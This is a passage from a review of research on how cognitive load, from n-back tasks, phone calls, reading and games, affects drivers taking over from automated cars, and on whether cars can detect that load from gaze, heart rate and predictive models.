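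Drivers touched the wheel just as soon after alphabetizing as after plain copying, but they braked later, at 2.52 seconds on average compared with 2.24. Separate bottlenecks would produce this pattern, but the evidence from 14 drivers is weak. The test across all the tasks in the experiment fell short of significance (p = 0.08), and the 90th percentile was 4.0 seconds for both versions. Drivers may also have looked up later from the harder text, in which case some of the delay was visual.

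Zeeb and colleagues found almost the same extra delay in steering, rather than braking, when drivers proofread instead of reading. Wandtner's drivers had to both brake and steer in a bend, which may have demanded more thought than braking on a straight road. Neither difference was significant. Together they make it plausible that heavy thinking delays drivers by about a quarter of a second, but they don't show that it does.

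### Is every kind of thinking the same?

An n-back task makes drivers remember a sequence, but a driver might instead be working out whether the battery will last or picturing the way to a hotel. Wang and colleagues compared these kinds of mental demand in 42 drivers. Each driver took over 21 times, under seven task conditions in each of three situations: leaving the motorway, passing an accident and entering fog. Besides the spoken n-back, drivers counted backwards from 3,000 in threes or fives, or listened to a description of a route and named the traveller's final direction. They had ten seconds to take over before the automation switched off.

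The researchers then asked whether each measure followed the load that drivers said they felt, the kind of task, or both.

| Measure | Followed rated load? | Differed by kind of task? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Yes, longer | Yes |
| Speed after the takeover | Yes, lower | No |
| Steering angle and lane position | No | No |
| Skin conductance | Yes, higher | No |
| Number of fixations | Yes, higher | No |
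| Pupil area | No | Yes |

Takeover time rose more steeply with workload when drivers counted backwards than when they did an n-back task. The difference was 0.07 seconds (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12). In their discussion, Wang and colleagues treat this as the total extra delay from counting backwards, which would be trivial. But in their results they describe it as a difference in slope, meaning 0.07 seconds for each point on a 21-point workload scale. If so, a ten-point rise in workload would delay a takeover by 0.7 seconds more when it came from counting backwards than from an n-back, and the n-back would badly understate the effect of some other mental tasks.

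The delay could come from how easily drivers can break off the task rather than from the kind of thinking it requires. The digits in an n-back arrive at intervals, so drivers can stop between them, whereas a driver halfway through a subtraction may want to finish it.

Drivers went about 0.2 metres per second slower for each point of rated load, or nearly 8 km/h slower over ten points. Wang and colleagues see this as caution. The lower speed is hard to call worse driving, since two of the three situations required drivers to slow down.

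Neither takeover time nor any measure of the manoeuvre was notably different with the spatial task than with the other tasks. This is some evidence against the idea, raised by Schnebelen and colleagues' results, that picturing a route would interfere with a takeover more than remembering digits. The evidence isn't strong, because the spatial task had only one level of difficulty and no situation required drivers to keep track of a car in the blind spot.

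### Reading, films and games

Tasks that take drivers' eyes off the road can delay a takeover by several seconds. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. Some of them read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. About 90% of the drivers who had only been monitoring the car had their hands on the wheel after 2.5 seconds. After Tetris, it took six to seven seconds for 90% to have their hands on the wheel, and 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have checked the mirror and speedometer.

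The car in that experiment kept driving safely until the driver took over, and stopped itself after ten seconds if the driver didn't. Drivers had little reason to hurry, so these are times for an unforced takeover, not the fastest possible one. They braked for a later hazard as promptly as people who had driven manually throughout. But a driver who takes the wheel after seven seconds without looking in the mirror is poorly prepared to change lanes.

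On a test track, participants took over more slowly after watching a documentary, or after reading a text and typing a summary, than after playing Tetris (Shi and Bengler, 2022, *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*). Each task lasted about 15 minutes, and the car seemed automated but had a hidden human driver.

Multiple resource theory does not easily explain this result, since Tetris requires vision, the hands and spatial judgment, just as driving does. Shi and Bengler argue that it is the wrong theory for Level 3 because it describes people doing two things at once, such as a Level 2 driver talking on the phone. A Level 3 driver stops one task and starts another, which means changing goals, suppressing the rules of the old task and activating those of the new one. On this view, similarity between the tasks helps, because a driver who is already judging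 shapes and movements has less to change.

The two theories lead to different predictions about the spoken n-back. If the earlier task competes with driving, remembering digits should do little harm. If the driver has to switch from one task to the other, remembering digits should be poor preparation for driving, though the driver can still watch the road before the takeover request. A direct test would compare a spoken n-back with an equally hard spoken spatial task. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of task, but they report a significant difference in takeover time only between arithmetic and the n-back, so the question remains open.

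Other rankings of everyday tasks are hard to reconcile. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety evaluation and prediction of takeover performance in automated driving*, compared four activities in a simulator. As Wang and colleagues summarize the results, drivers took over worst after detecting errors, then monitoring, then texting, and best after conversing. The results for detecting errors and conversing fit the experiments with proofreading and spoken sentences. The result for monitoring is odd, because if "monitoring" meant watching the road, drivers should have taken over much better after it than after texting. *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* (2025) links both videos and games to a higher risk of crashing, so it doesn't support the idea that games are a good choice.

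### Planning a route for work

*Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt* (Kusch and Frank, 2023), a report for Germany's accident insurers, combined nine simulator studies with 463 participants. Across all kinds of non-driving tasks, the minimum time to collision was 1.09 seconds shorter on average, a small to moderate standardized effect of 0.33 (interval 0.03 to 0.63). There were too few studies to tell which features of a task caused the harm, so the average can't be applied to the n-back or any other single activity.

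While the car drove itself, 69 people planned delivery routes for an imaginary caterer by dragging places into order on a screen. After about half an hour, with the car travelling at 60 km/h, they were asked to take over within ten seconds, and the task disappeared. They took over by pressing a button on the wheel, on average 2.51 seconds after the request, compared with 2.41 seconds on a drive without the task.

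This result is reassuring only about when drivers accepted control, not about when they knew what to do with it. Drivers had to press a button to take over, because the researchers had disabled taking over by braking or steering. Drivers who had been planning routes were also somewhat less likely to remember the speed limit at the takeover, which Kusch and Frank interpret as a sign that they acted quickly without fully understanding the scene.

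In a test with an earlier version of the same task, drivers took over far more reliably when the car warned them. Researchers from Dresden University of Technology and the vehicle-testing company DEKRA put 36 drivers, by DEKRA's count, in a real automated car at 50 km/h on the Lausitzring circuit, with a safety driver ready to brake. All of them took over in time when the car warned them. At other times, without warning, the car ran a stop line, drifted towards the opposite lane or swerved around an obstacle that wasn't there. According to DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022), 58% to 89% of drivers doing the tablet task failed to take over in time, compared with 24% to 61% of those who were only watching, depending on the fault.

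Kusch and Frank add that many of the drivers doing the task did not notice that anything was wrong and so never reacted. These drivers were looking at a tablet, so the result can't be applied directly to a spoken n-back. It does agree with the preprint on urban hazards, in which a 2-back impaired drivers most when they had to spot the danger themselves. Real-road evidence comparing spoken and handheld tasks before the same takeover would be more useful, but none of these track experiments provides it.

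### How heavy is a phone call?

A task that occupies the right resources can still occupy too much of them. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014), researchers at the University of Utah used experiments in a laboratory, a simulator and a real car to rate the mental workload of everyday activities. Their scale ran from 1, for driving with no other task, to 5, for a test in which people solve sums while memorizing words.

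Listening to the radio or an audiobook was in category 1 for cognitive load, and conversation was in category 2, whether drivers talked to a passenger, on a handheld phone or hands-free. The load from conversation was therefore about a quarter of the way from that of undistracted driving to that of the memory test. Dictating and managing messages by voice was more demanding than any other everyday task in the comparison.

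The task at the top of this scale was not an n-back, so the scale doesn't show where a 2-back would fall. Still, the 2-back's high ratings for mental demand at Leeds suggest that it is much more demanding than a chat with a friend. If so, its small effect on braking suggests that phone calls probably have little effect on braking too. The Munich drivers who played Twenty Questions over a hands-free link were also not significantly slower to take over. However, these results are averages, and a call about a sick child may affect a driver more than a call about dinner, even though both involve listening and speaking. Drivers in the Utah experiments were presumably having more conversations of the second kind.

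Holding a phone adds little mental workload on the Utah scale, but holding a tablet impaired takeovers the most in Wandtner's study. A measure of mental workload is therefore a poor guide to which activities are safe in an automated car. Having a hand free matters less during manual driving because the other hand is already on the wheel.

### What an n-back can stand in for

An n-back represents an everyday activity fairly when it occupies the same bottlenecks to about the same degree.

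| Activity | Closest n-back | What the n-back gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radio or audiobook | Blank-back, with digits to hear but not remember | Little, though a good story may hold more attention |
| Hands-free call | Spoken 1-back or 2-back | A 2-back is probably harder than most calls, but easier to forget afterwards |
| Voice messages | Spoken 2-back | No message to compose, and no urge to check the screen |
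| Mental arithmetic | Spoken 2-back | It may delay takeovers less |
| Reading or video | N-back on a mounted screen | No text or plot to follow |
| Texting with phone in hand | None | Nothing to put down |

The last row matters most for safety. Drivers held nothing during the spoken task at Leeds or while using the mounted tablet in Du and colleagues' study, so a null result from either doesn't show that handheld phones are safe. Kusch and Frank rate tasks that involve holding something, or that stop the driver from seeing the road, as unsuitable during automated driving. They rate mentally demanding tasks as possibly unsuitable. They don't rate any task as proven suitable, because failing to find harm doesn't show that there is none.

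They overstate the result of Peng and colleagues' 0-back experiment, which they cite as part of their case against mental tasks. They say it showed less safe takeovers, especially among older drivers, but the task affected both age groups about equally and did no clear harm.

Hands-free calls are the most important activity to match to an n-back level, because they are both common and legal in many places. Researchers could have the same people hold real conversations and do spoken 0-back, 1-back and 2-back tasks while the car drives itself, using the Detection Response Task throughout to measure how quickly they respond. Some of the calls would have to be ones the participants cared about. If people responded about as slowly during calls as during the 1-back, the 1-back takeover results would be the ones to apply to calls.

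## Can some cognitive load help a driver stay ready?

A light mental task might keep a driver alert on a long, dull drive, but the evidence that it improves takeovers is weak. Most of the researchers who report signs of a benefit used automated drives of a few minutes at most, which gave drivers little time to get bored.

### The case for giving drivers something to do

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has to watch for a failure that may not come for hours. With so little to do, drivers may start to daydream or get sleepy, and then respond slowly when they have to take over. Researchers call this state underload. On this view, a driver chatting to a passenger could be better prepared than one staring at the road in silence.

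*Effect of cognitive load on drivers state and task performance*, by Melnicuk and colleagues, cites two studies that offer some support for the idea that cognitive load can help drivers stay ready. In a 2013 study by Saxby and colleagues, fatigue from having too little to do slowed drivers' responses to emergencies. In a 2017 study by Clark and colleagues, younger drivers answered takeover requests faster when they had a distracting task.

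The argument assumes that performance follows an inverted U, rising as load increases from very low to moderate and falling as it becomes high. The simplest version is

performance = *b*₀ + *b*₁*L* + *b*₂*L*²,

where *L* is load and *b*₂ is negative. Performance then peaks at *L* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂).

*Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) traces the curve to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which originally described physiological arousal. Researchers later applied its right-hand side to overloaded drivers and its left-hand side to underloaded drivers of automated cars. But arousal and cognitive load differ, since someone can be wide awake with nothing in working memory or drowsy while reciting digits.

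The curve is also easy to fit to almost any result afterwards. In an example Biondi gives, several teams found that drivers responded more slowly on the Detection Response Task when the automation was on. Biondi's own team took this as a sign of underload, while others took it as a sign that supervising the car adds load. Slow responses fit both explanations, so Biondi recommends collecting other evidence, such as drivers' ratings or recordings of brain activity.

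An experiment that compares only two levels of load can also miss an inverted U. If drivers took 2.4 seconds to take over with no task, 2.1 seconds with a 1-back and 2.4 seconds with a 2-back, comparing only no task with the 2-back would show no effect. Goodridge and colleagues made only that comparison, so their finding that braking was similar with and without the 2-back at both time budgets doesn't rule out a benefit from a lighter task.

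### When doing nothing felt harder

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), from Villanova University, is the most recent argument for underload. In a simulator, 38 drivers with an average age of 28 each took over six times. While the car drove itself, they did a spoken 2-back, had a conversation or had no task. A voice then asked them to take control. In half the takeovers, a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped, and in the other half, a crashed vehicle blocked the left lane.

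How long the manoeuvre took depended heavily on the type of hazard. The researchers timed it from the driver's first input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. With no task, it averaged 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less for the crash. The 2-back changed the time for the pedestrian by only 0.05 seconds.

The hazard seems to matter, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of load because its estimate for the 2-back is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, so the experiment could have missed a change of two seconds. The longer manoeuvres with the pedestrian weren't necessarily worse, because stopping for someone in the road naturally takes longer than steering round a wreck. The pedestrian also came earlier in the session, when drivers had less practice.

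Drivers seemed to brake less for the crash after the 2-back or the conversation. In total, their braking reduced their speed by about 18 metres per second with no task, but by only 12 or 13 after either task. Drivers who braked less may have passed the crash more smoothly or been less cautious. The researchers did not measure how close drivers came to a collision, which would have helped to show which explanation was right.

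Surprisingly, drivers rated mental demand lower with the 2-back than with no task. The ratings were 2.7 versus 3.9 after the pedestrian event, and 1.9 versus 4.2 after the crash. Drivers also reported less effort and frustration with the 2-back, and thought they had performed better. At Leeds, by contrast, the 2-back roughly doubled ratings of mental demand.

Azimi and colleagues suggest that supervising a car with nothing else to do is demanding because the driver has to stay ready for a rare event while their mind wanders. The 2-back task and the conversation may have given drivers something specific to concentrate on. The researchers propose that future cars might give drivers a light, structured task, and they don't assume that banning tasks is the safest choice.

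### Other explanations for the Villanova ratings

Drivers gave their ratings after the car had stopped, so they may have been rating the takeover more than the minutes before it. Those who had just been remembering digits may have found it a relief to stop and drive, and so rated the takeover as easy by comparison, while those with no task had only the takeover to rate. Asking for one rating just before the takeover request and another after the manoeuvre would separate ratings of the takeover from ratings of the minutes before it.

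Skin conductance seemed to support the ratings, but the difference may come from how the researchers counted brief rises in it. Before the pedestrian event, drivers averaged 4.9 rises with no task and about 2.0 with the 2-back, but the rates, 3.3 and 2.7 per minute, did not differ significantly. Dividing the average counts by the average rates gives a rough estimate that the automated drive lasted about a minute and a half with no task and 45 seconds with the 2-back. If so, drivers with no task had more rises mainly because their drive was longer.

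It would also mean that the drives were too short to cause much underload. A driver who has supervised a car for 90 seconds in a laboratory, wearing sensors and expecting a hazard, is unlikely to be in the same state as someone two hours into a motorway journey.

The heart and brain measurements aren't clear evidence of underload either. Heart rate variability showed no overall effect of the tasks. In a separate analysis of the crash events, it was lower with the 2-back than with the conversation, which suggests the 2-back took more effort.

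The researchers also used light sensors on the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Oxygen was significantly lower in the pedestrian event with conversation and in the crash event with the 2-back than in the pedestrian event with no task. It was not significantly lower in the other two combinations of task and hazard. Azimi and colleagues first suggest that driving and the task competed for the brain's resources, which implies that drivers had too much to do. Later they treat the same result as a sign that the tasks relieved underload, which implies that drivers had too little to do without them.

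The researchers also consider that drivers may have neglected the tasks to watch the road, since they knew a takeover was coming. In that case, the 2-back loaded them less than intended. One could check this from their answers, because drivers who had stopped trying should have made more mistakes.

Above all, underload matters for safety only if it makes takeovers worse, and this experiment could hardly have detected that. It started timing at the driver's first input, so it left out the delay between the takeover request and the response, where drowsiness should show most clearly. The simulator recorded the car's motion only once a second, and the researchers then smoothed speed and acceleration over five readings, about the time in which a driver can start and finish an emergency stop.

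### Some signs of a benefit

*Measuring drivers' takeover performance in varying levels of automation* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found better driving under cognitive load. The study tested 21 people in a simulator, combining five driving modes, from manual to highly automated, with three levels of cognitive task.

Drivers reported less workload when the car was partly or highly automated than when they drove manually. But at high levels of automation they reacted more slowly, wandered more in the lane, left it more often and came closer to a collision. In the highly automated car, a demanding cognitive task helped them brake and follow other vehicles more safely, and carry out instructions better. Lu and colleagues suggest that automation had given drivers too little to do and that the task raised their workload to a moderate level.

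This is the pattern an inverted U predicts, because the task helped when driving demanded least. But the task reportedly improved only some of the measures that automation had worsened, and lane keeping was not one of them. The study tested 15 combinations of driving mode and task on several outcomes in a sample of 21, so a few favourable differences could easily arise by chance. The result needs repeating, with the researchers stating in advance which measure they expect the task to improve.

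*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) reports that Ma and colleagues varied the workload of a Tetris game across five levels in 2020 and found that drivers took over best after a moderate level. Five levels are enough to distinguish a curve from a straight line, so this study came closer to showing how performance changes across the full range of workload. But Tetris occupies the eyes and hands as well as the mind, so the result is weak evidence about the best level of a spoken task. Performance after a slow game might change because drivers were bored or because they had time to glance at the road.

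### Worst in the middle?

Hwang, Choi and Kim found in *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance* that drivers doing a moderately hard task performed worse than those with no task, contrary to what we would expect if moderate load helped. They recruited ten drivers from each age group from the twenties to the sixties. Each drove a simulated Level 2 car at 50 km/h, 27 metres behind another vehicle. After one to two minutes, either that vehicle braked suddenly or a pedestrian stepped out from one side. Drivers received no takeover request and had about two seconds to prevent a collision.

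Each of the 50 drivers did this with no task and with several spoken or listening tasks. In the "texting" task, they answered everyday questions through a voice assistant. A separate group of 25 people had rated how demanding the tasks were.

| Task | Rated demand | Average reaction time | Safe takeovers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 s | 43 |
| 0-back | 10.9 | 0.88 s | 41 |
| Audiobook | 11.0 | 0.91 s | 38 |
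| Texting by voice | 28.6 | 1.02 s | 34 |
| 1-back | 34.6 | 0.96 s | 34 |
| 2-back | 57.3 | 0.98 s | 36 |

Drivers reacted significantly later with the texting task, the 1-back and the 2-back than with no task. They made significantly fewer safe takeovers with the two moderate tasks, texting and the 1-back (p = 0.036 for each), but not with the 2-back (p = 0.094). Hwang and colleagues therefore describe the effect of task demand as nonlinear.

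That description has little evidence behind it, because the 2-back and the 1-back differ by only two safe takeovers out of 50. The simplest reading of the table is that harder tasks did more harm up to a point, after which the harm stayed about the same.

The researchers' explanation for the levelling-off is more convincing. Of the 17 drivers they interviewed afterwards, 13 said they had deliberately paid less attention to the hardest task in order to watch the road. The task results fit this account, as accuracy on the 2-back was about ten percentage points lower in the car than in practice, while accuracy on the 1-back hardly changed. Drivers seem to have put driving first when the task became too hard, but carried on with both when it felt manageable.

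Hwang and colleagues also argue that drivers who neglected the 2-back were more likely to brake and steer together. The model behind this claim produced an odds ratio of about 10²⁰ for one effect, so it almost certainly did not fit the data properly.

The important comparison for the inverted U is between no task and an easy one. The 0-back and the audiobook were light tasks that might keep a bored driver alert, but neither shortened reaction times or led to more safe takeovers. However, these drivers had been driving for less than two minutes, too short a time to get very bored, and had practised for the hazards beforehand. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a light task helps at the start of a drive, but almost no evidence about whether it helps in the second hour.

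### How long driving takes to settle

Cognitive load might also speed up or slow down the return to normal driving after a takeover. Melnicuk and colleagues devised a way to measure this with 38 drivers in a simulator at the University of Warwick. The car drove itself for about two and a half minutes, on city streets or a motorway, while drivers did a 0-, 1- or 2-back task, reading digits from a phone on the windscreen and answering aloud. After a ten-second countdown, they drove by hand for a minute.

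To find when a signal such as lane position settles, the researchers average it across drivers for each second. To test whether it settles at 15 seconds, they keep the first 14 seconds as separate points, merge the 15th to the 60th into one average, and fit a straight line to the result. They repeat this for every possible time and choose the one that gives the best fit. The signal moves steadily towards its later level until that time, then flattens out.

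By this method, drivers' average lane position on the motorway took 13 seconds to settle after the 0-back, 17 after the 1-back and 22 after the 2-back. The amount they wandered took under five seconds to settle after the two easier tasks and ten seconds after the 2-back. Drivers also wandered about four centimetres more after the 2-back than after the 0-back.

The method measures how long a change lasts, not how large it is. A driver who drifts five centimetres over 20 seconds would count as settling later than one who swerves half a metre and recovers in 10 seconds. The researchers also give a single time for each condition, with no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether 13, 17 and 22 seconds really differ. Their other tests seem to overstate how certain the results are. They report an F statistic of 433, a very large value, for a speed difference of at most 0.4 mph, which suggests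 that they treated the many readings from each driver as independent.

The tasks ranked differently by heart rate on the motorway, where it took 23 seconds to settle after the 0-back, 18 after the 1-back and 16 after the 2-back. A driver whose heart rate has settled may therefore still be correcting the car's position.

Melnicuk and colleagues also suggest that the motorway left drivers underloaded and that the n-back may have raised their load to a better level. They base this on one measure of heart rate variability, which did not fall further between the 1-back and the 2-back. But lane keeping got worse as the task got harder, which suggests the opposite. The experiment had no condition without a task, so it can't show whether a 0-back is better or worse than no task.

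### When load changes suddenly

A takeover may be hard partly because a driver who has been doing almost nothing suddenly has to understand a scene and act. The change in cognitive load could therefore matter as well as its level. Wagner's 2023 North Carolina State University thesis, *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, examined a related change, in which the load of a memory task differed from one drive to the next.

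In two online experiments, 72 and 85 people respectively watched videos of a simulated Level 2 car and pressed a button when they would take over. Before each video, they saw a grid of arrows for one second and had to remember the route it showed. They did three trials under one of two levels of load, then three under the other. In the first experiment, the hazards were ambiguous, such as a car swerving nearby. In the second, the automation failed.

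The level of load alone had no significant effect on takeovers in either experiment. Its effect depended on the order of the trials and on whether load had gone up or down. In the first experiment, for example, people did better under low load on the first trial of each set of three. But on the second trial, they responded at the right time more often under high load (55% of cases) than under low load (40%).

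Wagner concludes that a change in load is demanding in itself, but no group stayed at the same load level for all six trials, so any change after the third trial could also come from practice or tiredness. The response times are also hard to interpret, because some averages were negative, meaning that people often pressed the button well before the hazard appeared. In the second experiment, people remembered the route about equally well under low and high load (79% and 77%), so the harder version may not have been much more demanding.

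Adding a group that kept the same load throughout would fix the main weakness. To apply the idea to takeovers, a study would also have to change the load when the driver is asked to take over. It could, for instance, compare drivers whose task stops at the request tone with drivers whose task tapers off over the minute before it.

### What would show that an optimum exists

A convincing test needs a condition with no task and at least three levels of load, such as a spoken 0-back, 1-back and 2-back. Drivers would have to take over better with a moderate task than with either no task or a hard one. A statistically significant curve is not enough, because drivers could still do best with no task. For example, takeover times of 2.0, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.4 seconds, from no task to 2-back, form a curve, but drivers are fastest with no task.

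The drives also have to be long enough for drivers to tire. If underload is the reason a task helps, the benefit should grow with time:

growth in benefit = (no task − moderate task after 40 minutes) − (no task − moderate task after 2 minutes),

using takeover times. A benefit that is just as large after two minutes must have some other cause. Researchers should also record a separate sign of sleepiness, such as how long the eyelids stay closed, so that they don't have to infer underload from the slow takeovers that it is supposed to explain.

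An experiment could test whether drivers take over faster with a moderate task than with either extreme of cognitive load. If the moderate task saved 0.3 seconds in both comparisons, and each driver's takeover times varied between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, testing about 40 drivers in every condition, each on a different day, would give at least an 80% chance of detecting both differences. Each long drive should contain only one takeover request, because frequent alarms would keep drivers awake. The request would surprise drivers less on later visits than on the first, so the order of the conditions has to vary between drivers.

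Forty minutes of n-back may be tedious enough to make drivers drowsy, so the same experiment should also test conversation. It should record mirror checks too, because a task that keeps drivers awake could still narrow their gaze, as the 2-back did at Leeds.

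## Can a car detect cognitive load and adapt to it?

In the laboratory, a driver's eyes and heartbeat often change during an n-back task, but there is little evidence that a car can use these changes to recognise cognitive load on a real road in a driver it has not measured before. Predicting a bad takeover is even harder, because drivers under load often take over well.

A driver doing a spoken 2-back task sits normally and looks at the road, so the car would have to infer cognitive load from small changes in the driver's body, all of which can have other causes.

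### What the signals respond to

| Signal | What else changes it | Could a production car record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of gaze | Type of road, traffic, looking at a screen | Yes, with a driver-facing camera |
| Pupil size | Light, surprise | Possibly, if the car can correct for light |
| Heart rate variability | Breathing, stress, tiredness | Most easily from a smartwatch |
| Skin conductance | Stress, heat, movement | From a wearable, though hand movements disturb it |
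| Brain activity | Head movement, other kinds of thinking | Not practically, as it needs sensors on the head |

Gaze is the most practical of these signals, and Bakhchina and colleagues tested it on by far the most people. They had 685 people manually drive a simulator on an empty highway and in a city, with and without a spoken n-back, for five minutes each time. One measure was stationary gaze entropy, which is lower when drivers keep looking at the same few parts of the scene. It fell during the n-back in 81% of drivers on the highway and 75% in the city.

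The researchers calculated these percentages, which they call accuracy, by comparing each driver with the same driver in the other condition, so chance alone would give 50%. The percentages don't show how well a working detector would perform, because a car would have to classify a single stretch of driving without knowing what the driver was doing. If the scores follow a bell curve, 81% means that the average change was 0.88 times the standard deviation of the changes. If each driver's two scores also correlate at 0.5, a single cut-off for all drivers would correctly classify only about 67% of stretches. A car that had learned a driver's usual gaze could do better.

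The type of road affected gaze more than the n-back did. Gaze entropy was higher in the city than on the highway for 92% of drivers, so the gaze of a driver under cognitive load in town can resemble that of an unloaded driver on a quieter road. A car can correct for this because its map and cameras show what kind of road it is on.

Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable the order of a driver's glances is. It would be harder to correct because the n-back lowered it on the highway but raised it in the city. The paper is also inconsistent about which road had the higher values.

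Drivers did 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks within the same five minutes, so the experiment can't show whether gaze can be used to tell levels of load apart. The researchers also excluded 183 of the 868 people they tested because of poor eye recordings or poor n-back scores, but a system in a customer's car would have to work even for drivers whose eyes are hard to track. The researchers work for Harman, a car electronics company, and some of them are inventors on patent applications for measuring a driver's mental state.

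In constant simulated daylight, nearly all the Leeds drivers had larger pupils during the 2-back, but the average difference was only 0.29 mm. Driving into a tunnel can change pupil size by much more.

Heart rate variability takes a while to measure. In *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers*, Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023) calculated it over 60 to 120 seconds. If a driver answers a phone call 20 seconds before a takeover request, a 90-second window ending at the request contains 70 seconds from before the call. A shorter window would reflect the call sooner, but ten seconds contain only about a dozen heartbeats, which is very few for measuring how much the time between them varies.

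Skin conductance may reflect stress more than load. In their n-back study, Wang and colleagues found no link between skin conductance and the workload drivers reported, though it was lower in drivers who trusted the automation more. In another analysis, apparently of the same 42 drivers, the team found that skin conductance rose with reported workload. Because these results conflict, a car shouldn't rely on skin conductance alone.

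Brain recordings are useful in research, but few people would wear an electrode cap while driving. The results can also be ambiguous, as they were at Villanova.

### How well do the models do?

A model used in cars has to work for drivers it was not trained on. Resting heart rate, pupil size and driving style differ so much between people that a model can learn to recognise individuals. If the same drivers appear in both the training and test data, it can score well by using what it learned about each person's usual behaviour. To test the model fairly, researchers need to keep every recording from some drivers out of the training data and test it on those drivers.

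#### DeepTake

*DeepTake*, a 2021 conference paper, describes a neural network with much higher reported accuracy than the 61% to 79% of earlier models. The researchers collected data from 17 drivers in a simulator, who each had 45 events in about an hour. The alarm was correct in 18 events and false in 18, and the other nine had a hazard but no alarm. For each event, the network used questionnaire answers and data from the ten seconds before the takeover request, including eye movements, heartbeat, skin conductance and the car's motion.

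The neural network predicted with 96% accuracy whether the driver would take over. It was 93% accurate at predicting whether takeover time would be under 2.6 seconds, over 6.1 seconds or in between. It was 83% accurate at predicting takeover quality, which the researchers judged by how far the car moved sideways. One of the simpler methods they tried reached 82% on quality, so the network added little there.

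DeepTake did not detect cognitive load. Its inputs included the driver's task (conversation, phone, reading or arithmetic), so the network did not have to infer what the driver was doing.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to new drivers. The researchers describe a random split, with 70% of the data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. But they also say that they kept each driver in a single group during cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly trains a model on one part of the data and checks it on another. They counted 2,560 observations from every ten-second window, and observations a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. With a random split, the network could therefore do well just by recognising which takeover an observation came from.

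#### An open dataset

Meteier and colleagues have published data that would allow a fairer test. The data come from 346 drivers in six simulator experiments, five of which simulated Level 3 driving. In one experiment, drivers did a 1-back or 3-back task, by ear or on a tablet, for 90 seconds at a time and rated the mental demand after each. In another, each driver took over nine times, after a visual 2-back, a spoken 2-back or no task.

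With these data, other researchers can check whether a model separates 1-back from 3-back, and whether the same signals predict how the takeover goes. Some of the ready-made files contain time windows that overlap by half, so splitting them at random would put some of the same heartbeats in both the training and test data.

#### From signals to workload to takeover

To study why bodily signals predict takeovers, Wang and colleagues analyzed 812 takeovers with a structural equation model, a statistical method for estimating chains of relationships. The signals were related to drivers' reported workload and their trust in the automation, which were in turn related to the takeover. None of the signals predicted takeover time or quality directly.

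Drivers who reported more workload took over later, but their takeover quality was no worse. Drivers with more trust also took over later, though more smoothly. The paper's published estimates and conclusion both include the link between trust and takeover time, but one sentence in the paper contradicts it.

The links are weak. For eye activity, which includes how often the eyes move and how large the pupils are, the published estimates combine as

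(0.080 × 0.202) + (0.290 × 0.137) = 0.056.

The first term is the path through workload, and the second is the path through trust. An increase of one standard deviation in eye activity is therefore associated with takeovers that are 0.056 standard deviations later. If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, that delay would be about 0.06 seconds. More than two-thirds of this association runs through trust, so a car that treated high eye activity as a sign of cognitive load would often be detecting something else. The researchers fitted the model to all of the data and did not test its predictions on other drivers.

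#### Awareness and spare capacity

Liang and colleagues compared how much a driver's situational awareness and spare mental capacity each add to a prediction. They started with 14 driver characteristics, such as age and driving experience, and used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees.

Predictions of when drivers would look at the road were typically off by 0.70 seconds, and adding awareness reduced that error to 0.63 seconds. Spare capacity helped more in predicting takeover time, reducing the error from 1.31 to 1.15 seconds. Adding both reduced it only to 1.12 seconds, which is still a large error when most takeovers last only a few seconds.

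A car could not make even these predictions in advance, because the most influential predictor of takeover time was how capable drivers felt, which they reported after the takeover. Some of the eye measures, such as how long drivers took to check a mirror, also seem to measure behavior during the takeover.

The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, but their description of the method doesn't mention keeping all of a driver's takeovers in the same fold. Each driver contributed about eight takeovers, and 14 personal characteristics are enough to identify almost anyone in a group of 57. The model may therefore have partly learned which drivers were slow.

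| Source | What it examines | Main result | Tested on new drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhchina and colleagues | N-back or no task | Gaze entropy fell in 75% to 81% of drivers | No, it compares drivers with themselves |
| DeepTake | Whether, when and how well drivers take over | 96%, 93% and 83% accuracy | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues | Links between signals, workload, trust and takeovers | Weak, indirect links | No |
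| Liang and colleagues | Reaction times and takeover quality | Takeover time off by about 1.1 s | Not stated |

### A loaded driver is not always a slow one

Even if a car could detect cognitive load perfectly, it would not reliably predict bad takeovers. At Leeds, the 2-back task clearly increased drivers' cognitive load, but they braked about as soon as they did without it. A car that treated all of them as unfit to take over would have been wrong about most of them. It would also miss drivers who were under little cognitive load but were holding a tablet.

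Imperfect detection makes this worse. Suppose drivers are heavily loaded for 100 minutes out of every 1,000, and a detector is right 80% of the time whether they are loaded or not. It would correctly flag 80 of the loaded minutes but wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Even when the warnings were correct, some of the loaded drivers might have taken over well.

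Besides monitoring the driver, the car can measure its own speed and detect whether there is a gap in the next lane. In the Delft data, traffic mattered much more than the n-back. A useful test of load detection would measure how much adding the driver's signals improves takeover predictions based on the road and traffic alone, using drivers whose data were not used to build the model.

### What could the car do about it?

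Detection needs to be more accurate when a false alarm has worse consequences. Some responses have so few drawbacks that the car can use them for every driver, without a detector.

#### Earlier requests

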